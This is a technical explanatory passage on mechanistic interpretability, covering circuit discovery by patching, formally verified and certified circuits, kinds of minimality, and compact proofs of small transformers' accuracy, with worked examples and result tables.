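A list of pixels or prototypes shows what a decision depends on, but not how the network computes it. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained networks. Its researchers look for circuits, which are sets of parts that produce a given behaviour. These parts can be neurons, convolutional filters, attention heads (units that combine information from different words in a language model) or the connections between them. A circuit shows which parts of the network are enough to produce the behaviour when the others are disabled. It doesn't replace a list of pixels, because even a circuit of ten neurons may depend on every pixel.

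### Replacing the rest of the network

A network can't run with parts missing, because later layers need a number from every neuron. Researchers therefore use patching, which replaces the outputs of the parts outside the circuit with other values. They can use zero, a fixed value such as each part's average output over sample inputs, or every value in a range.

Suppose a network computes a score by adding the outputs of two neurons. For one image, the neurons output 6 and 1.5, so the score is 7.5. The circuit consists of only the first neuron, and its score must stay within 1 point of the network's. If zero replaces the second neuron's output, the score is 6 and the circuit fails. If the neuron's average output of 1.2 replaces it, the score is 7.2 and the circuit passes. If the replacement can be any value the neuron can output on similar images, from 1 to 2, the score is between 7 and 8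 and the circuit passes for every value.

Setting a neuron's output to zero is the simplest choice, but the neuron may never output zero in normal use, so later layers may receive values that did not occur in training. An average is more typical, but it is still a single value. Most methods test a circuit only on sample inputs, and a small change to the input or the replacement values can make the circuit fail.

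### What a verifier can prove about a circuit

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to prove that a circuit agrees with its network on every input in a region. Write $f_G$ for the score the full network gives the correct class, $f_C$ for the circuit's score and $\delta$ for the largest difference allowed. The circuit is input-robust if

$$\forall z \in \Omega:\ |f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \le \delta,$$

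where the parts outside the circuit have fixed values, such as zero. It is patching-robust if the input stays at $v$ and the removed parts may take any values that they would have together on some input $z$ in the region:

$$\forall z \in \Omega:\ |f_C(v \mid \text{removed parts as on } z) - f_G(v)| \le \delta.$$

An ordinary verifier handles one network at a time, so the program joins the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. To check input-robustness, it gives both halves the same input, and the verifier proves a limit on the difference between their scores. To check patching-robustness, it gives the full network the altered image and the circuit the original, and extra connections carry the removed parts' outputs from the full network into the circuit.

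Neither property guarantees that the circuit makes the same decision as the network. Both limit only the score of the correct class, so another class could still score higher in the circuit.

### Four kinds of minimality

Hadad and colleagues use a small example to distinguish four meanings of "minimal". A network reads two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and has six parts. Part 1 outputs $x_2$. Parts 2 and 3 both output $x_1$. Parts 4 and 5 both output 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. Part 6 always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1. Parts 2 and 3 cancel, and so do parts 4 and 5, so the network always outputs $x_2$. A circuit must give the same output as the network when the outputs of the removed parts are replaced with zeros.

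| Kind | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part cannot be removed | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | No single part can be removed | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | No part or group of parts can be removed | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

(The paper's own example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal is parts 1 to 5, but removing any one of those changes the output, so that circuit is also locally minimal.)

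For sufficient explanations of inputs, local and subset minimality are the same, because fixing more features never breaks the guarantee. For circuits they can differ, because adding parts can break the guarantee. In the example, part 1 works alone, adding part 2 spoils the output, and adding part 3 repairs it. A program that removes one part at a time can therefore get stuck at parts 1, 2 and 3, much as the deletion procedure can get stuck with probabilistic explanations.

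The main algorithm applies the deletion procedure to parts of the network instead of pixels. It makes one pass from the last layer back to the first and removes each part if the verifier proves that the circuit keeps the required property without it. For a network with 34 parts, this takes 34 queries. Repeating the pass until nothing more can be removed guarantees local minimality but takes up to 595 queries. A binary search needs about six queries but guarantees only quasi-minimality.

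One pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a circuit never breaks the property. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding parts is safe in this way under three conditions. The circuit must be input-robust and patching-robust at once, the region for the removed parts must contain the region for the input, and any values that two groups of parts can take separately must also be possible together. Researchers can arrange the first two conditions, but the third is hard to meet because all parts respond to the same input, so some combinations may never occur. Hadad and colleagues don't report checking the third condition for their trained networks.

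Under the same conditions, the counterpart of a contrastive set for circuits is a blocking set, a group of parts whose removal breaks the property. The smallest circuit is the smallest set that includes at least one part from every blocking set. A program can list the small blocking sets and use them to compute a lower bound on the circuit's size, as Bassan and Katz did for pixels. For 34 neurons, there are 6,579 groups of up to three to test. In tests on 50 images of digits, no circuit was smaller than its bound, and some matched it.

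### How large the proven circuits are

The networks in these experiments were very small. The digit network had about 10,500 weights and 34 neurons, in layers of 13, 11 and 10 (one table in the paper gives the total as 31). In the other networks, the parts that could be removed were convolutional filters. Each circuit had to work for three images, which came from the same class except in the aircraft task. The sampling method checked only those images, whereas the verifier covered a small region around each. Both methods set the removed parts to zero.

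| Network | Parts in the network | Circuit from sampling | Proven circuit | Sampled circuits that were input-robust | Time for a proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19% | 612 s |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 47% | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 28% | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 10% | 180 s |

The guarantee added between one and three parts to a circuit on average, but finding the circuit took minutes instead of a fraction of a second. In a closer comparison on digits, the proven circuit included most of the sampled one and about four more neurons. The sampled circuits were therefore nearly right, but they usually failed on some input close to the images used to find them.

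A proven circuit's size, like the length of a pixel explanation, depends on the settings. For digits, it rose from 15.8 to 28.8 neurons when the permitted change in brightness went from 1 to 5 per cent. Cutting the tolerance $\delta$ from 2 to 0.5 points raised it to 22.0. Size also depends on what the circuit must preserve. Circuits that had to keep only half of the predicted class's lead over the runner-up had 12.0 neurons, while those that had to keep all ten scores within 4 points had 28.1.

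Patching-robust circuits can be small because the removed neurons still pass on much of what they computed. On digits, these circuits averaged 17.0 neurons, fewer than the circuits found by sampling with zeros (20.0) or averages (19.2), but the removed neurons could only take values that they have on nearly identical images. If the region shrank to the original image, every removed neuron would keep its original output and the empty circuit would pass. In the tests that required both kinds of robustness, one run returned an empty circuit, and Hadad and colleagues excluded it. A wider region makes the test stricter, and at 5 per cent the circuits grew to 23.2 neurons.

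### Circuits that do not depend on the choice of examples

Verifiers can't yet handle large language models. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a different kind of guarantee, which can be computed for larger networks. It guarantees that the circuit stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces a few of the examples used to find it. The program runs an existing circuit-finding method 1,000 times, each time after deleting some examples at random. In the main image tests, it deletes each example with a probability of 60 per cent and keeps a part of the network only if the runs give enough confidence that the method would select that part more than 95 per cent of the time. This ensures, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that no single edit to the examples changes the certified choices.

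The certified circuits were also smaller than those found by the ordinary method. On a number-comparison task in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the certified circuit had 1 per cent of the connections and the ordinary circuit had 4 per cent, though both solved the task every time. In ResNet-101, a large image network, the most accurate certified circuits kept 34 per cent of the channels, compared with 70 per cent for the most accurate ordinary ones.

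The image results are hard to read as explanations of the network, though. The full network classified 78 per cent of the photographs correctly, and the certified circuits 95 per cent. On a collection of difficult photographs, the network scored 7 per cent and the circuits 94 per cent. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100 per cent on crocodiles. The circuits may show which channels provide evidence for a class, but they don't reproduce the network's mistakes. The guarantee covers only which parts the program selects, not how those parts behave.

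### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Circuits explain a network's behaviour on a few inputs or one task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to explain a network's behaviour on all inputs, and measured the explanation's size by the length of a proof. The idea is that someone who understands how a network works can prove that it is accurate without running it on every input.

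Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one layer and one attention head. On average, the models were right 99.92 per cent of the time. The researchers then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy. They measured the length of each proof by the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to calculate the bound.

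The brute-force proof runs the model on all $64^4$ inputs, about 17 million, and counts the correct answers. This gives an exact bound on accuracy, but the proof takes about $2^{47}$ operations and requires no understanding of the model. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) similarly criticises an earlier account of networks that add numbers on a clock face, because it listed one layer's behaviour for every input and so was as long as the behaviour it described.

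Gross and colleagues shortened the proof by working out the mechanism. The attention head gives each number a weight that is multiplied by about 3.4 with each step up in size, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, and their order hardly matters.

Because the head computes a weighted average, a mixture of smaller numbers can't do more harm than the most harmful of them would alone. The proof can therefore show that the model handles 50, 12, 31, 7 correctly by checking simpler inputs such as 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 31, 31, 7. It then needs to consider only combinations of three numbers (the largest, the last and one other), which makes it about four million times shorter. The bound drops to 95.3 per cent, partly because when the model fails on a simple input, the proof can't count any mixture that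 depends on that input as correct.

An even shorter proof considers two numbers at a time and assumes the worst case for the remaining one. This is safe because the mechanism gives much smaller numbers little weight. The table gives average bounds for the 151 models. The last column gives an estimate of how many separate values someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour, if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right.

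| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Three numbers at a time | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Two numbers at a time | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Two at a time, with cheaper estimates of the weights | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% | $2^{13}$ |

The brute-force figure of $2^{30}$ is the size of a table with 64 output scores for each of the 17 million inputs. The estimates in the last row take less computation, but they hardly shortened the proof because the program still had to multiply out the matrices that describe how the head copies numbers. The bound was also much worse.

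A proof's length is informative only alongside the bound it proves. For example, the claim that accuracy is at least 0 per cent has the shortest possible proof but explains nothing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, which correspond to the columns for proven accuracy and operations. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

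*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used such proofs to test an explanation of networks that learn operations from abstract algebra. Earlier researchers had claimed to understand these networks but had missed much of their structure. The new explanation led to good bounds for a large share of the models. Many of the models for which it failed turned out to work differently, so failed proofs were useful for finding networks that the explanation did not fit.

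### How small errors add up

A bound gets looser wherever the proof combines worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose the correct answer's lead is the sum of two terms. For some inputs they are −3 and 4, and for others 4 and −3. The lead is always 1, so the model is always right. A proof that adds the worst value of each term gives a lower bound of −6, which can't guarantee that the model is right. Gross and colleagues avoid some of this loss by moving the part of one term that varies with the other into the other's calculation. Without this step, the 70.2 per cent bound falls to 34.9 per cent.

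The part of the model that the explanation leaves out is harder to handle. In these models, one simple pattern accounts for nearly all of the attention weights and is about 620 times stronger than the next. The remainder looks like noise. The weights come from multiplying several matrices, and simplifying each matrix first would take less computation. But the proof must then cover the case where the small errors combine in the most damaging way. The resulting limit on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the accuracy bound useless.

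Depth makes this worse. If layer $l$ can magnify an incoming error by a factor of at most $K_l$ and adds an error of at most $e_l$, the total error $\varepsilon_l$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l.$$

With $K_l = 3$ and $e_l = 0.1$ in every layer, the limit is 0.1 after one layer, 4 after four and about 2,950 after ten. In a real network, many errors may cancel, but a proof can use this only if someone can show why they cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason.

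*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses this inequality in a plan to construct such proofs automatically. A crosscoder is a separately trained network that describes the activity in many layers of a model as a combination of a few recurring patterns from a common list. The paper calls these patterns features, but they are internal, unlike the input features of earlier sections. The proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest pattern mattered and counts the rest as error. This gave meaningful bounds for single layers of a small model that writes children's stories, but the errors for the whole model were too large to guarantee anything.

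Training the crosscoder with a penalty on patterns that share a neuron reduced part of the error. The penalty raised the strongest pattern's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 60 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy in the description. Stronger penalties raised the share further but made the description worse.

Another response is to give up guarantees about the worst case. Gross and colleagues suggested estimates that hold for typical errors, and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents one. The method estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any inputs. It tracks averages, correlations and more complex statistics from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was more accurate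 than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of over 100. These networks had random weights, however, and the theoretical guarantee covers the average error over many such networks, not the worst error for a particular trained network.

### Whether a short circuit or proof is readable

A list of 16 neurons is not necessarily easier to read than a list of 180 pixels, because a neuron has no obvious meaning, while a reader can see where a pixel is. Each first-layer neuron in the digit network combines 784 pixels, each with its own weight. Hadad and colleagues looked at one filter that was in a proven circuit for a picture of a bird but not in the sampled circuit. It responded strongly to the area below the bird, where most of an adversarial change was. They suggest that the filter may help to stabilise the circuit, but this is a guess from one image. The proof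 shows that the circuit works with the filter in it, but doesn't explain what the filter does.

Some parts of a circuit are easier to describe. Anani and colleagues show the images that most strongly activate the channels in a circuit for digital watches. The certified channels responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the channels the program dropped responded to hands and wrists. Such images suggest what a channel detects, but the guarantee doesn't cover the description.

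Even a complete network with very few parts can be hard to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC doesn't think researchers are close to fully understanding them, and *AlgZoo* argues that explaining models with a few hundred weights probably has to become easy before anyone can fully explain a large language model.

Proof length is also a poor measure of reading time. At 50 operations a page, the shorter proofs for the four-number models would fill about 42,000 pages, but nobody has to read them because a computer does the arithmetic. A person reads the argument for why the arithmetic gives a valid bound, which Gross and colleagues leave out of the length because it is so much shorter than the calculation. A proof with a shorter calculation can need a longer argument. The brute-force proof runs the model on every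 input and counts the correct answers, which takes one sentence to explain, while the proofs with the shortest calculations need many pages of algebra.
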